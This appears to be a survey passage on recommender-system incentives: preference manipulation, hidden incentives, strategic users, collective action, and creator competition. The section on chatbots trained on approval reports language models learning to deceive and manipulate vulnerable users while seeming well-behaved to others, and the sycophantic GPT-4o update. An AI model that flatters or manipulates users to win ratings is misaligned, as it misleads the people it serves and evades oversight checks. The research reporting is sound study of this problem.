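A system that maximises engagement on the next visit recommends history, while one that maximises the total over six or more visits recommends gossip, even if nobody programmed it to change the user's interests. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons why some tastes may be more profitable than others. The platform may have more content for them, or people with strong tastes may engage more than people with mild ones. Standard engagement measures don't account for the change itself, so a system could completely replace someone's preferences and still appear to do well.

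The argument requires a system that can learn about delayed effects, which reinforcement learning is designed to do. Carroll and colleagues cited work at YouTube, Meta and elsewhere that had used it to improve real recommenders. But in 2026 De Pasquale and colleagues described such recommenders as still largely experimental and not widely deployed. If they are right, most platforms have relied on systems that predict immediate reactions, which weakens the case that recommenders are already choosing items for their long-term effects on taste.

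### Hidden incentives

However, short-sighted training may not be enough to prevent this. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) study algorithms that change the distribution of their own inputs. An incentive to do so exists whenever the change would improve performance. The researchers call the incentive hidden if the learning algorithm wouldn't learn to act on it with any amount of training, and revealed if it would.

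They built very simple tests to tell the two apart. In one, a model makes two predictions each round, and the targets vary randomly around zero, so the most accurate prediction for both is zero. But if the model predicts more than 0.5 for one target, the other target stops varying in the next round. If that target's variance is 1, the model can steer it by accepting an extra squared error of just over 0.25 now to avoid an average squared error of 1 in the next round. Ordinary gradient descent did not do this, because it adjusts each prediction to reduce the current error.

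The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many models side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and slightly alters the copies' settings, such as the learning rate. This often produced models that made the wrong prediction, above 0.5, even though the loss function had not changed. Models that happened to predict above 0.5 had easier targets by the time they were compared, so the procedure copied them.

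In another test, an agent played a prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. Cooperating lowered the agent's current reward and raised its reward in the next round. The agent was meant to maximise only its current reward, so it should always have defected. Both population-based training and Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, sometimes failed the test by producing agents that cooperated.

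Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose choices affected which users stayed and what they were interested in. Recommenders produced by population-based training changed users' interests earlier, faster and more. They also changed the user base more at the same level of performance. The simulation shows that changing the training procedure can make a recommender exploit users' reactions more. It can't show that real users react this way, because the researchers built these effects into it.

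Companies could create a similar effect without population-based training. If engineers test several short-sighted recommenders and keep the one with the best user retention after three months, they select for long-term effects, including any that come from changing users.

As a remedy, the paper proposes context swapping, which moves each model to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a model makes its targets easier to predict, another model then gets the benefit. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation. The method is meant to remove the incentive to change people without creating an incentive to keep them the same, because people should be able to change their minds in response to good arguments.

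### Estimating and penalising the change

Carroll and colleagues argue that, before deploying a recommender, a company should predict how it will change users' preferences and check the predicted change against some standard. To make the prediction, they train a neural network on records of which items users saw and which they chose. The network estimates each user's current preferences, assuming a known relationship between preferences and choices. They can then use it to simulate what the user would choose from a new recommender's list, add that choice to the user's history and repeat.

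To judge the result, they compare the preferences u that the recommender produces with "safe" preferences u_safe. If the user chooses items x₁, x₂ and so on, the distance between the two is

D = Σₜ E[⟨xₜ, uₜ⟩ − ⟨xₜ, u_safe,ₜ⟩],

which is the part of the engagement that would disappear if the user had the safe preferences instead. Take the user's original tastes as the safe ones in the gossip example. Over six visits, gossip earns 3.9, but the same items would have been worth only 0.4 each, or 2.4 in total, to the original user. Subtracting the difference of 1.5 from the platform's reward would make history the better choice again, at 3.6.

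The researchers tested this on simulated users, whose preferences changed according to a model from economics. The reinforcement-learning recommender drove preferences towards a single point, and a short-sighted recommender did so less strongly. The trained network predicted these changes almost as well as a method that had access to the true rules. On the paper's measure, the reinforcement-learning recommender scored 35 per cent worse than the short-sighted one, which scored 40 per cent worse than a recommender penalised for shifting preferences.

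The last comparison favours the penalised recommender, since the researchers trained it to do well on this kind of measure. The short-sighted recommender's result is more informative. It also moved preferences a long way, so looking only one step ahead doesn't make a system neutral. Applying the method to real people would be harder, because a network trained on one recommender's records has to predict reactions to lists that users have never seen, and nobody can check its estimates against users' true preferences. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had yet measured the extent of manipulative influence in practice.

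### Whose preferences count

Whether a change in a user's preferences counts as a problem depends largely on which preferences are treated as safe. Carroll and colleagues start with the user's initial preferences, but call this a very crude proposal because people change their preferences all the time. By that standard, a student's coming to love jazz through recommendations would count as a problem. Dean and Morgenstern's goal of keeping tastes stationary has the same flaw.

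Their other proposal is to use natural shifts, the changes that would happen without the recommender. They approximate these by simulating a user who gets random recommendations. This allows for some change, but the effects of random recommendations depend on what is in the catalogue. In Dean and Morgenstern's model, they can pull tastes towards the catalogue's dominant direction. If half the catalogue is gossip, growing fonder of gossip may count as natural. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, the natural shifts went in the opposite direction to those under the other recommenders, so a penalty based on the natural shifts would favour a particular change. The researchers describe safe shifts as a cautious region that leaves out many harmless changes, and accept that the penalty will sometimes fall on harmless recommenders.

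*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines the problem more generally. Suppose the user in the example starts out valuing history at 0.6 and gossip at 0.4, and after many visits values history at 0.2 and gossip at 0.9. The original preferences favour history, while the final ones favour gossip. The usual practice, which is to judge each recommendation by the user's preferences at the time, also favours gossip if the user visits often enough. But the system itself created the preferences that favour gossip. Ruling out whatever the original preferences disfavour prevents this, but it also blocks changes that people would later be glad of, such as learning to enjoy exercise.

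"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight definitions of what a system should aim for when preferences can change. Each either allowed influence that seems undesirable or was too cautious to permit beneficial changes, and the paper concludes that there may be no straightforward solution. A company can't avoid a value judgement by choosing a formula, but it can still compare several baselines and look more closely at a recommender that does badly on all of them.

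### Chatbots trained on approval

Training chatbots on users' ratings creates a similar incentive, because a flattering or deceptive answer may earn a higher rating than an honest one. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users who rated such behaviour highly. When only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else, so a check on average behaviour could easily have missed the problem. Adding safety training or filtering the training data with another model helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

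OpenAI had a related problem with real users in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, so eager to agree with people that the company withdrew the update within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Tests with a small group of users had looked positive, although some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues reported that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50 per cent more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who received flattering answers about personal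 conflicts became more convinced they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated these answers higher and were more willing to use the model again, so training on their ratings would have rewarded the flattery.

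## Users who act to shape their own recommendations

Most recommenders treat clicks and skips as evidence of taste. If a listener skips a song, the system lowers its estimate of how much they like such songs and plays fewer of them. But a listener who knows this may skip a song they enjoy, or sit through one they don't, to influence what the system plays next. Researchers call such people strategic users. They can change their behaviour without any change in taste. Unlike most applicants in strategic classification, they often want the system to estimate their preferences more accurately.

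Suppose a listener would get 1 unit of enjoyment from playing a Christmas song and nothing from skipping it. If they play it, the platform follows it with ten more Christmas songs, worth 0.2 units each. If they skip it, they get ten songs from their usual mix, worth 0.5 each.

| Choice | This song | Next ten songs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Skip | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The listener gains overall by skipping a song they enjoy, and the platform records the skip as a dislike. By the same reasoning, a listener who loses 1 unit of enjoyment by sitting through a dull song gains overall if doing so improves the next ten songs by more than 0.1 units each.

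The result depends on how strongly the platform reacts. If one skip changed only a tenth of the songs that followed, each later song would be better by 0.03 on average. The effect would have to last for more than 33 songs to make up for the skipped song.

### When the platform gains and when its data mislead it

*User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) models this behaviour as a repeated game. The platform commits to a rule for choosing recommendations and keeps updating its beliefs about the user. A naive user clicks on whatever they like, while a strategic user knows the rule and chooses the pattern of clicks that will bring the best recommendations once the platform's beliefs have settled.

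In the paper's main example, the platform recognises only three kinds of user: those who click on horror films, those who click on comedies, and those who click on both. Suppose it has ten films of each genre, and a user likes eight of the horror films and four of the comedies. If the user clicks on all twelve, the platform shows both genres equally, and the user likes 60 per cent of what they see. If the user ignores the comedies, the platform shows almost nothing but horror, and the user likes 80 per cent. Ignoring the comedies helps because the platform's categories are too crude to capture this user's tastes. The platform also gains, because the user clicks on more of what it shows.

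Cen and her co-authors proved that a user's strategic behaviour never lowers the platform's payoff if the algorithm is fixed and the platform and the user want the same thing. The result also holds in some cases where their goals only partly align, such as when the platform values every click and the user values only clicks on films they like.

Problems arise when the platform considers a new algorithm. In the paper's example, it plans to show fewer toxic films. In an extreme version of this plan, it removes six of the horror films the user likes and the six comedies the user dislikes. Four films of each genre remain, and the user likes two of the horror films and all four comedies. Because the user has never clicked on comedies, the platform predicts that the click rate will fall from 80 to 50 per cent, and it may abandon the plan. In fact, the user would switch to clicking only on comedies,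 and the rate would rise to 100 per cent.

A more detailed model of the user doesn't necessarily solve this. Cen and colleagues proved that even a platform able to represent almost any pattern of behaviour can badly mispredict its payoff from an algorithm very close to its current one. For some users, the error can be nearly as large as the whole range of payoffs the platform might have predicted. This is a worst-case result, and it doesn't establish how often real platforms come near such errors. Adding categories can even lower the platform's payoff. A new category may match a strategic user's clicks more closely but lead to recommendations the user likes less, so the user changes their behaviour again.

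Platforms might look for signals that users don't think to control, such as how long they pause on a post, but users may find out and start to scroll differently. Cen and her co-authors propose designing algorithms that give users no reason to behave strategically and also guarantee them a minimum average payoff. The guarantee is necessary because random recommendations would also give users no reason to behave strategically. Their suggestions include better ways to give feedback and a choice of several algorithms. In the example, a setting for "mostly horror" would let the user click on comedies without spoiling their recommendations.

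### Standing apart from the majority

Strategic behaviour can harm users even if the platform's goals match theirs. *Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) shows this with a model in which each new user goes through a trial phase. In this phase the platform shows varied content and records what the user watches. It bases later recommendations on that record.

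In their example, majority users enjoy "majority" and mainstream videos, and minority users enjoy "minority" and mainstream videos. The platform recommends minority videos to anyone who has watched a minority video, and to anyone who has watched no majority or mainstream videos. It recommends majority videos to everyone else, but minority users never enjoy these. Suppose minority users like 90 per cent of mainstream and minority videos. Suppose also that the trial shows one video on average, with each category equally likely, and that later recommendations matter twice as much as the trial.

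A minority user who watches whatever they like has a 19 per cent chance of ending the trial with a mainstream video on record but no minority one. The platform then classifies them as a majority user. Avoiding mainstream videos removes this risk. If enjoying a video is worth 1, a user who avoids them loses 0.30 on average during the trial and gains 0.35 afterwards, a small net gain of 0.05.

Haupt and his co-authors also conclude that minority users will watch minority videos they dislike, and so appear more stereotypical than they are. Under the rule above, a user who already avoids the other categories would gain nothing by doing this, because the platform recommends minority videos to them anyway. (The paper's calculation requires users to meet both of the rule's conditions, although the stated rule requires only one.) But it can benefit the user if the minority is small and the platform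 treats an empty record as a sign that the user belongs to the majority. A user who watches every minority video in the trial then loses 0.03 and gains 0.04.

This behaviour can leave the whole group worse off. Haupt and colleagues proved that, with two types of user, each member of a group would be at least as well off if nobody in the group distorted their choices. When minority users avoid mainstream videos, the platform learns that the minority doesn't watch them, so a minority user who does watch one looks even more like a member of the majority.

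The paper proposes three remedies. The platform could act as if the minority were somewhat larger than its data suggest, so that users it is unsure about get minority content more often. It could promise to ignore mainstream viewing when choosing recommendations, which the paper calls an automatic incognito mode. Minority users could then watch mainstream videos without affecting their recommendations, but the platform would have less information about users who have no other viewing history. It could also choose trial content that users are likely to enjoy and that reveals more about their tastes.

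Haupt and his co-authors argue that platforms can take explicit feedback, such as likes, at face value, because pressing a button doesn't require giving up anything enjoyable. But people can also press it to influence later recommendations. In a survey after the experiment described next, one participant reported hating a Blink-182 song but giving it a thumbs-up to hear more punk. The rating was useful for choosing what to play next, but it misrepresented the participant's opinion of the song.

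### The music-player experiment

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested whether people adapt to what they believe about an algorithm. They recruited 750 people online and analysed data from 657, after excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved very unusually. Participants used a custom music player for two five-minute sessions, in which they could like, dislike, skip, restart or jump around within songs. The player chose songs at random, so differences in the recommendations couldn't explain differences in behaviour.

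The researchers varied two things independently. They told half the participants that the study was testing a music-discovery algorithm, which would recommend songs to them at the end. They told the rest that the study would use their behaviour to learn what people in general like. Before the second session, they told a random third of participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another third that it would give more weight to listening time. They gave the remaining third no such information.

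The table shows the estimated effects on behaviour in the second session. The first two columns of results compare participants with those who were told nothing about the algorithm, and the last compares participants promised recommendations with those who weren't.

| Outcome | Told that likes matter | Told that listening time matters | Promised recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes and dislikes | +2.9 | −3.0 | +3.6 |
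| Skips within five seconds | no clear effect | no clear effect | +3.0 |
| Clicks on other controls | no clear effect | no clear effect | +6.9 |
| Average listening time (log scale) | no clear effect | no clear effect | −0.2 |
| Variation in listening time (log scale) | −0.2 (uncertain) | +0.2 (uncertain) | −0.3 |

The effects on likes and dislikes are large. Participants told that likes matter gave 11.7 likes and dislikes on average, while those told that listening time matters gave 6.4. The standard error of each of the three effects in that row is about 0.7, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. The two results marked uncertain were not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

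Cen and colleagues give three reasons why their results can't all be due to an experimenter demand effect, in which participants do what they think the researchers want. First, the promise of recommendations affected all five outcomes, even though it didn't mention any particular behaviour and each participant saw only one version of the study's description. Second, people told about listening time gave fewer likes and dislikes, although their instructions didn't mention either. Third, the promise affected age groups differently. It added 5.6 fast skips among participants under 35 but only 1.3 among older ones, whose likes and dislikes rose more.

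The evidence from the promise is the most convincing, because participants probably could not have guessed that the researchers expected more clicks on the pause button. The age difference is weaker evidence, since only the difference in fast skips was statistically significant. The promise also added more likes and dislikes among people who often use music services (4.7) than among occasional users (1.5). This fits the idea that people make more effort when they care more about future recommendations.

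If people use likes to get better recommendations, learning that likes matter should have more effect on those who expect recommendations, but the researchers found no clear sign of this. They suggest that participants assumed from experience that likes are the best way to influence a music service, whatever the instructions. Alternatively, people who learned that likes matter may just have been trying to help the study.

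The experiment also doesn't show that participants hid or misstated their tastes, since someone who gives 12 ratings instead of 6 may rate every song honestly. All participants heard songs drawn at random from the same pool, so a platform that compared the two groups would still be wrong to take more likes as a sign of better songs. But this is a milder problem than users skipping songs they enjoy.

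### How common it is

Evidence that people misstate their tastes comes mainly from what they say about their own behaviour. After the experiment, Cen and colleagues asked participants whether they ever try to "talk" to their algorithm or "hide" things from it. About 47 per cent described clearly strategic behaviour on other platforms, 28 per cent described none, and the rest gave unclear answers. Some withheld likes from songs they enjoyed to avoid hearing too many similar ones. Others used private browsing or kept a separate account for links from friends. In an earlier survey of TikTok users by Haupt and colleagues, nearly 60 per cent said they actively shaped their feeds. One respondent gave likes to animal videos to get away from darker content.

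These percentages are rough. ChatGPT classified the later survey's answers in ten separate sessions, and the share it labelled strategic had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The question gave examples of strategic behaviour, which may have prompted people to recall or agree with them. Neither survey shows how often people act this way, so someone who uses private browsing once a month counts the same as someone who weighs every click.

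Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023) expect most users simply to choose what they like best. In *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, they write that strategic behaviour by users, "if existent at all, is likely to be relatively limited". They think creators and sellers have more reason to behave strategically.

The disagreement is partly about definitions. Boutilier and his co-authors accept that a listener might play a song they don't like so that the system recommends more by the same artist, but they call this planning if the listener believes that the system follows a fixed rule or works in the listener's interest. They would call it strategic if the listener were trying to counter a system that promoted content for other purposes. Under the definition in the music-player study, both cases are strategic.

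The remaining disagreement is about how much effort users put into shaping their recommendations. Boutilier and colleagues doubt that users reason about the whole system, and the game-theoretic models above do assume that users know the platform's rule, which real users have to guess. Boutilier and colleagues set out a research agenda and did not measure users' effort. The experiment did measure it, but it lasted only minutes, and the researchers told many participants what the algorithm was tracking.

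A longer experiment on a real platform could help decide between these views. The platform could tell a random group of users how much weight it gives to likes, without changing its algorithm, and follow them for several months. It could also ask users to rate some songs in private, with a credible promise not to use the ratings for recommendations. If the informed users' clicks drifted further from their private ratings than other users' clicks did, and the difference lasted, the platform would have to allow for strategic behaviour. If the difference was small or soon disappeared, Boutilier and his co-authors would be right about the practical importance of strategic behaviour, even if surveys suggested otherwise.

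### Acting as a group

A single user rarely affects what a platform recommends to others, but a group can. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) credits a 2023 paper by Hardt, Mazumdar, Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic with formalising algorithmic collective action, in which users coordinate their behaviour to steer a machine-learning model towards a shared goal. Participants might all change their data in the same way, or withhold it in a "data strike".

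A small group can have a large effect if it concentrates on cases that are rare in the rest of the data. Suppose fans of a little-known band control a share α of the playlists used to train a music service's model. In each of their playlists, they put the band's song directly after one of several agreed "signal" songs. The model recommends the song that most often follows the current one. Let ξ be the share of other people's playlists that contain a signal song, with at most one in each. Let Δ be the largest lead any other song has over the band's song in how often it follows a signal song in those playlists, as a share of the times a signal song appears.

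After a given signal song, the fans fail only if the rival's lead in other people's playlists is at least as large as the number of fan playlists using that signal. The signal songs on which they fail can therefore make up at most a fraction Δξ(1−α)/α of the fans' own playlists. For the rest, the model learns to recommend the band, so the fans' success rate is at least

1 − ((1−α)/α)·Δ·ξ.

If ξ is 1 per cent and Δ is 10 per cent, fans with 0.1 per cent of the playlists have almost no guarantee of success. With 0.2 per cent, they succeed in at least half the cases, and with 1 per cent, in at least 90 per cent. Using rarer signal songs lowers ξ, so fewer fans are needed, but the recommendation reaches fewer listeners.

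The calculation assumes that the model always recommends the most common next song. *Crowding Out The Noise* notes that the properties of the learning algorithm affect whether a group succeeds. It studies firms that train with differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can change the model. This tends to make collective action harder, because a group's influence comes from its members' data.

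*Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Baumann and Mendler-Dünner on promoting songs by reordering playlists. If a model predicts each song from the ones before it, fans can promote a song by choosing which one it follows in their playlists. The best choice is a song that no other song follows very often. If the most common next song follows a famous hit 10 per cent of the time, the fans need about one playlist for every ten ordinary playlists that contain the hit. At 1 per cent, they need about one for every hundred.

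Every recommendation the band gains this way replaces one for another artist. A single rival may bear the whole loss if all the fans use the same signal song, but using many signal songs spreads the loss over many artists. Listeners may lose too, because the model now recommends a song that few people outside the group chose to play at that point.

Groups can also interfere with each other. If two groups use the same signal song for different bands, this model recommends at most one of the bands after it, so at least one group's work is wasted. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* finds that the outcome depends on the groups' sizes and on how well their aims agree. *Sync or Sink* (2025) and *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) also study several groups acting at once. Free-riding is another obstacle, because each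 fan benefits from the campaign whether or not they rearrange their own playlists.

Users who act together can also help people outside their group. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025), the majority likes popular items, a minority likes niche ones, and the recommender explores too little to learn what the minority wants. The paper gives conditions under which majority users can improve the minority's recommendations by rating niche items higher than they think the items deserve.

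Suppose 90 users rate film A at 1 and film B at 0, while ten rate A at 0 and B at 1. The recommender uses matrix factorization and keeps only patterns in the ratings whose singular value, a measure of strength, is above 4.5. A group of n users who all give one film a 1 and the other a 0 forms a pattern of strength √n. The majority's pattern has a strength of 9.5 and the minority's only 3.2, so the system discards the minority's pattern and recommends A to everyone. If 20 majority users raise their rating of B to 0.9, the weaker pattern's strength rises to 4.6, and the system keeps it. Minority users then get B, and everyone in the majority still gets A.

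Minority users don't always benefit when more majority users help. If all 90 majority users rated B at 0.9, the recommender would treat a liking for B as part of a liking for A. The strength of the second pattern would fall to 2.3, and the recommender would suggest A to minority users again. The majority therefore has to coordinate how many people take part, which is difficult without knowing how the recommender works.

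Some fans do organise on this scale. *Sync or Sink* cites a 2021 news report about Taylor Swift fans who shared tips on making the old version of her album *Fearless* disappear when she released a new recording, and a February 2025 study of how millions of fans work out together how algorithms behave and coordinate to influence them. Such campaigns show that large groups are willing to coordinate, but a song may rise during one because fans played it more, because the recommender showed it to other people, or both. To separate these effects, researchers would need to compare how often the platform recommended the song to people outside the campaign with how often it recommended similar songs without campaigns.

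## Creators who make content for the algorithm

Creators who adapt to a recommender have their own income at stake, unlike fans who rearrange their playlists for someone else's benefit. In 2018 BuzzFeed's chief executive warned that a change to Facebook's main feed was boosting junk and divisive content (Hron, Krauth and colleagues, 2022, *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms*). *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2022) reports that musicians have changed the length and structure of their songs to suit Spotify's algorithm and payment rules.

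Most models of this behaviour follow the same steps. The platform announces a rule for recommending content. Each creator then decides what to make and pays a one-time production cost, however many people watch. The recommender allocates users' attention, and creators earn money according to how many people see their work (exposure) or how much people interact with it (engagement). Researchers look for a Nash equilibrium among the creators.

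### A contest for one user

Suppose P creators compete for a single user, whose attention is worth 1 to the creator who wins it. An item of quality q costs q² to make. The platform recommends the highest-quality item and breaks ties at random.

This game has no pure equilibrium, in which every creator settles on one quality. If two creators tie for first place, either can win outright by making a slightly better item. A creator who is already ahead can save money by lowering quality a little and still win.

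The game does have a mixed equilibrium, in which creators choose their quality at random. Let F(q) be the chance that a creator's quality is below q. Someone who chooses q beats all P − 1 rivals with probability F(q)^(P−1), so their expected profit is

F(q)^(P−1) − q².

Creators will randomise only between choices that earn them the same profit. Making nothing earns 0, so every other choice must also earn 0, which gives

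F(q) = q^(2/(P−1)), for q from 0 to 1.

| Creators | Average quality, 2/(P+1) | Expected best quality, 2P/(3P−1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.67 |

More competition therefore lowers even the best quality on offer. The creators' total spending always averages 1, the full value of the prize. With more creators, more of this money goes into work that nobody sees.

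Few real creators choose the quality of their content at random. Jagadeesan and colleagues interpret the randomness in their model as differences between creators, some of whom put in more effort than others.

The equilibrium also discourages newcomers. If two creators follow it, a third who makes an item of quality q beats both with probability q² × q² = q⁴, which is less than the cost, q², for every quality between 0 and 1. Zhu, Xie and Cheung (2025), in *Entry Barriers in Content Markets*, prove a general version of this result for platforms that pay creators by rank. It assumes that all creators have the same costs, that perfect quality costs more than the total reward, and that another creator joining doesn't raise the payment for any existing rank. It also assumes that the newcomer expects the others to keep their current strategies. If they adjusted to the new equilibrium, the newcomer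 would break even.

### Dividing the reward

A platform could show the second-best item some of the time, or pay creators in proportion to quality, instead of giving everything to the winner. The table gives the results for three creators with the same costs as before.

| Rule | Average quality made | Average quality seen | Profit per creator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0 |
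| Top two share equally | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Shares proportional to quality | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.22 |

Sharing the reward between the top two items gives creators a reason to make decent work that probably won't come first. But users then see the second-best item half the time, and the best item is worse than before.

*Optimal Contest Beyond Convexity* (Golrezaei, Hajiaghayi and Shin, 2026) works out how a platform should pay creators by rank when making content of quality q costs a creator q^β. Winner-takes-all always maximises the quality users see. If β is above 1, paying everyone except the last-placed creator equally maximises the average quality of the content made. A platform that cares about both should pay nothing for last place, equal amounts for the ranks between first and last, and possibly more for first. The paper also proves that no pure equilibrium exists if any two ranks receive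 different payments, which extends the earlier result for winner-takes-all.

Proportional payment removes the incentive to outdo a rival slightly, because a tiny improvement brings only a tiny increase in income. If each additional unit of quality costs at least as much as the one before, there is exactly one pure equilibrium. In the example, however, quality is much lower under proportional payment.

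This rule also changes when creators enter. Zhu and colleagues show that a creator joins if the first small amount of quality costs less per unit than 1 divided by the total quality already on offer. Entry therefore depends on the cost of making poor work. With costs of q², the first small amount costs almost nothing, so another creator always has reason to join. Zhu and colleagues also find that entry fees, which the platform can add to the reward pool, can improve overall quality.

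Generative AI could weaken this barrier. Dean and colleagues note that text generators let people mass-produce spam for search engines. In the proportional model, a tool that made mediocre content very easy to produce would attract more creators, even if it didn't help anyone make excellent content. If it also made excellent content easier to produce, existing creators would have a reason to improve their work.

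### Choosing a genre

With more than one user, creators also have to decide which users to please. Jagadeesan and colleagues represent each user's tastes and each item as a vector, as many recommenders do. The direction of an item's vector is its genre, and the vector's length is its quality. The cost of making an item is that length raised to the power β, and the platform shows each user the item that scores highest for them.

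Suppose one user likes only comedy and another likes only horror. An item with one unit of either genre costs 1 to make. An item with one unit of both has length √2, so it costs 2^(β/2). If β is 2, the combined item costs 2, the same as making two separate items. If β is 4, it costs 4, twice as much as making two separate items.

This is why creators specialise when β is high enough. For two equally large groups of users whose tastes are an angle θ apart, the threshold is

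β* = 2/(1 − cos θ).

It is 2 for the comedy and horror fans, whose tastes are 90° apart, and 4 for tastes 60° apart. The number of creators does not affect this value.

Below the threshold, all creators choose the same genre and compete only on quality. That genre is the compromise that maximizes the product of all users' scores. With three comedy fans for every horror fan, it is 30° from pure comedy, so an item of length 1 scores 0.87 with comedy fans and 0.5 with horror fans.

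Jagadeesan and colleagues prove, under some smoothness conditions, that above the threshold any equilibrium with two groups of users has infinitely many genres, so creators don't simply split between comedy and horror. With two creators and β = 4, one equilibrium has items that all have length 0.84 and cost 0.5 to make, but vary in their mixture of comedy and horror. An item at an angle θ from pure comedy wins the comedy fan with probability cos²θ and the horror fan with probability sin²θ. These probabilities add up to 1, so every mixture earns the same expected profit of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

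Competition eliminated all profit in the contest for one user, but here creators can keep some because they often make different things and so compete less on quality. If they all choose the same genre, profit is always zero. The paper leaves open whether users gain more from variety than they lose from weaker competition.

The researchers also fitted lists of tastes to ratings by 943 MovieLens users. The estimated threshold generally fell as the lists grew longer, so a platform that describes tastes in more detail may encourage creators to specialise. The researchers used real data only for the users' tastes and assumed the creators' costs.

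### Exploration can discourage niche content

Hron and colleagues leave out costs and hold quality fixed, so creators choose only a genre. The platform shows a user each item with a probability proportional to

exp(score/τ).

If the temperature τ is close to zero, the user almost always sees the highest-scoring item. A higher τ, which can result from the platform exploring, spreads attention over more items.

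Suppose there are ten creators and equal numbers of comedy and horror fans. Nine creators make an even mix of the two genres, which scores 0.71 with everyone. If the tenth does the same, they get 10 per cent of the exposure. If they make pure comedy instead, they score 1 with comedy fans and 0 with horror fans. At τ = 0.1, this raises their exposure to 34 per cent. At τ = 1, their exposure falls to 9 per cent, because the platform shows comedy fans so many other items that the better match adds little exposure.

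Hron and colleagues prove that once the exploration parameter τ is high enough, if all other creators cater to the average user's taste, no creator can gain more than a negligible amount by doing otherwise. Exploration helps a recommender discover good niche items when content is fixed, but creators who respond to exploration may stop making such items.

The paper also proves that a mixed equilibrium always exists in this game. A pure one may not exist, whether or not the platform explores.

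Hron and colleagues propose auditing a recommender before deployment by simulating how creators would respond. An ordinary randomised test is poorly suited to this because creators take time to adapt and their work usually reaches users in both the test and control groups. In an audit based on MovieLens and Last.fm data, the simulated creators converged on the same content when τ was 1. With MovieLens, where 71 per cent of users were men, the simulated creators aimed more of their content at men when the lists of tastes were longer.

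### Errors that creators build on

When a platform estimates users' tastes from noisy data, regularisation pulls the estimates towards zero, most strongly for kinds of content with little data. *Lower Bias, Higher Welfare* (Wang, Xu and Li, 2025) studies how much regularisation a platform should use when creators respond to its estimates.

Suppose a user's true taste is 0.8 for popular content and 0.6 for niche content. The user has rated 90 popular items and 10 niche ones. A regularisation strength of 10 multiplies the true values by 90/100 and 10/20, giving estimates of 0.72 and 0.30. If the platform can recommend only purely popular or purely niche items, this error does no harm, because popular content still ranks first. But if creators tailor their work to the estimates, they will include too little niche content, and the user's score for an item of length 1 will fall from a possible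 1 to 0.97.

In the paper's theoretical model, which has one user and two types of content, regularisation should therefore be weaker when creators compete if the user prefers popular content. If the user prefers niche content, regularisation should be weak whether or not creators compete. Weaker regularisation also worked better under competition in simulations that combined real MovieLens and Amazon ratings with simulated creator responses.

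### Exposure, engagement and neglected users

Creators' choices can leave some users without anything they like. Suppose 60 users want cookery videos and 40 want chess videos. Two creators each choose one topic, and the platform shows every user one video. If both make cookery videos, each gets 50 views, because the chess fans have nothing else to watch. A creator who switched to chess would get only 40. If the platform pays creators by the view, neither has a reason to switch, and the 40 chess fans get videos they don't want.

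If the platform pays only for views by people who like the topic, two cookery creators earn 30 each. One of them can earn 40 by switching to chess, which gives all 100 users what they want. With 70 cookery fans and 30 chess fans, though, both creators would still choose cookery, because half of 70 is more than 30.

*How Bad is Top-K Recommendation under Competing Content Creators?* (2023) measures such losses by the price of anarchy, which is the highest possible total welfare divided by the welfare in the worst equilibrium. Earlier work had found that this ratio could be as high as 2 when the platform recommends a single item. The 2023 paper proves that it is at most

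1 + O(1/log K)

if the platform shows K items, with K above 1, users' choices are slightly random, and creators compete for engagement. The possible loss shrinks slowly as the list grows. Going from 10 items to 100 only halves the part of the bound above 1.

Another approach is to reward each creator for the value they add. Zhu and colleagues credit Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz (2018) with a rule based on the Shapley value, which averages a creator's contribution over every order in which creators could have joined. The rule provides stability and a form of fairness.

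### Clickbait

The case for engagement is weaker if creators can raise it without pleasing anyone. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, let creators invest in both quality, which users like, and clickbait or other tricks, which they dislike. Let q be an item's quality and g its amount of clickbait, and suppose that

engagement = q + g
cost = q + 0.1g
benefit to the user = 1 + q − g.

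The user rejects any item with a negative benefit, and the platform recommends the most engaging of the rest.

Clickbait raises engagement with less effort than quality does, so creators use as much as the user will tolerate. The user tolerates clickbait up to g = 1 in content with no quality, and each further unit of clickbait requires an additional unit of quality. The items with the most clickbait therefore also have the highest quality. Immorlica and colleagues prove that this holds in every equilibrium if all users have the same tolerance and clickbait takes some effort to produce.

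With two creators, the recommended item has these average values in equilibrium:

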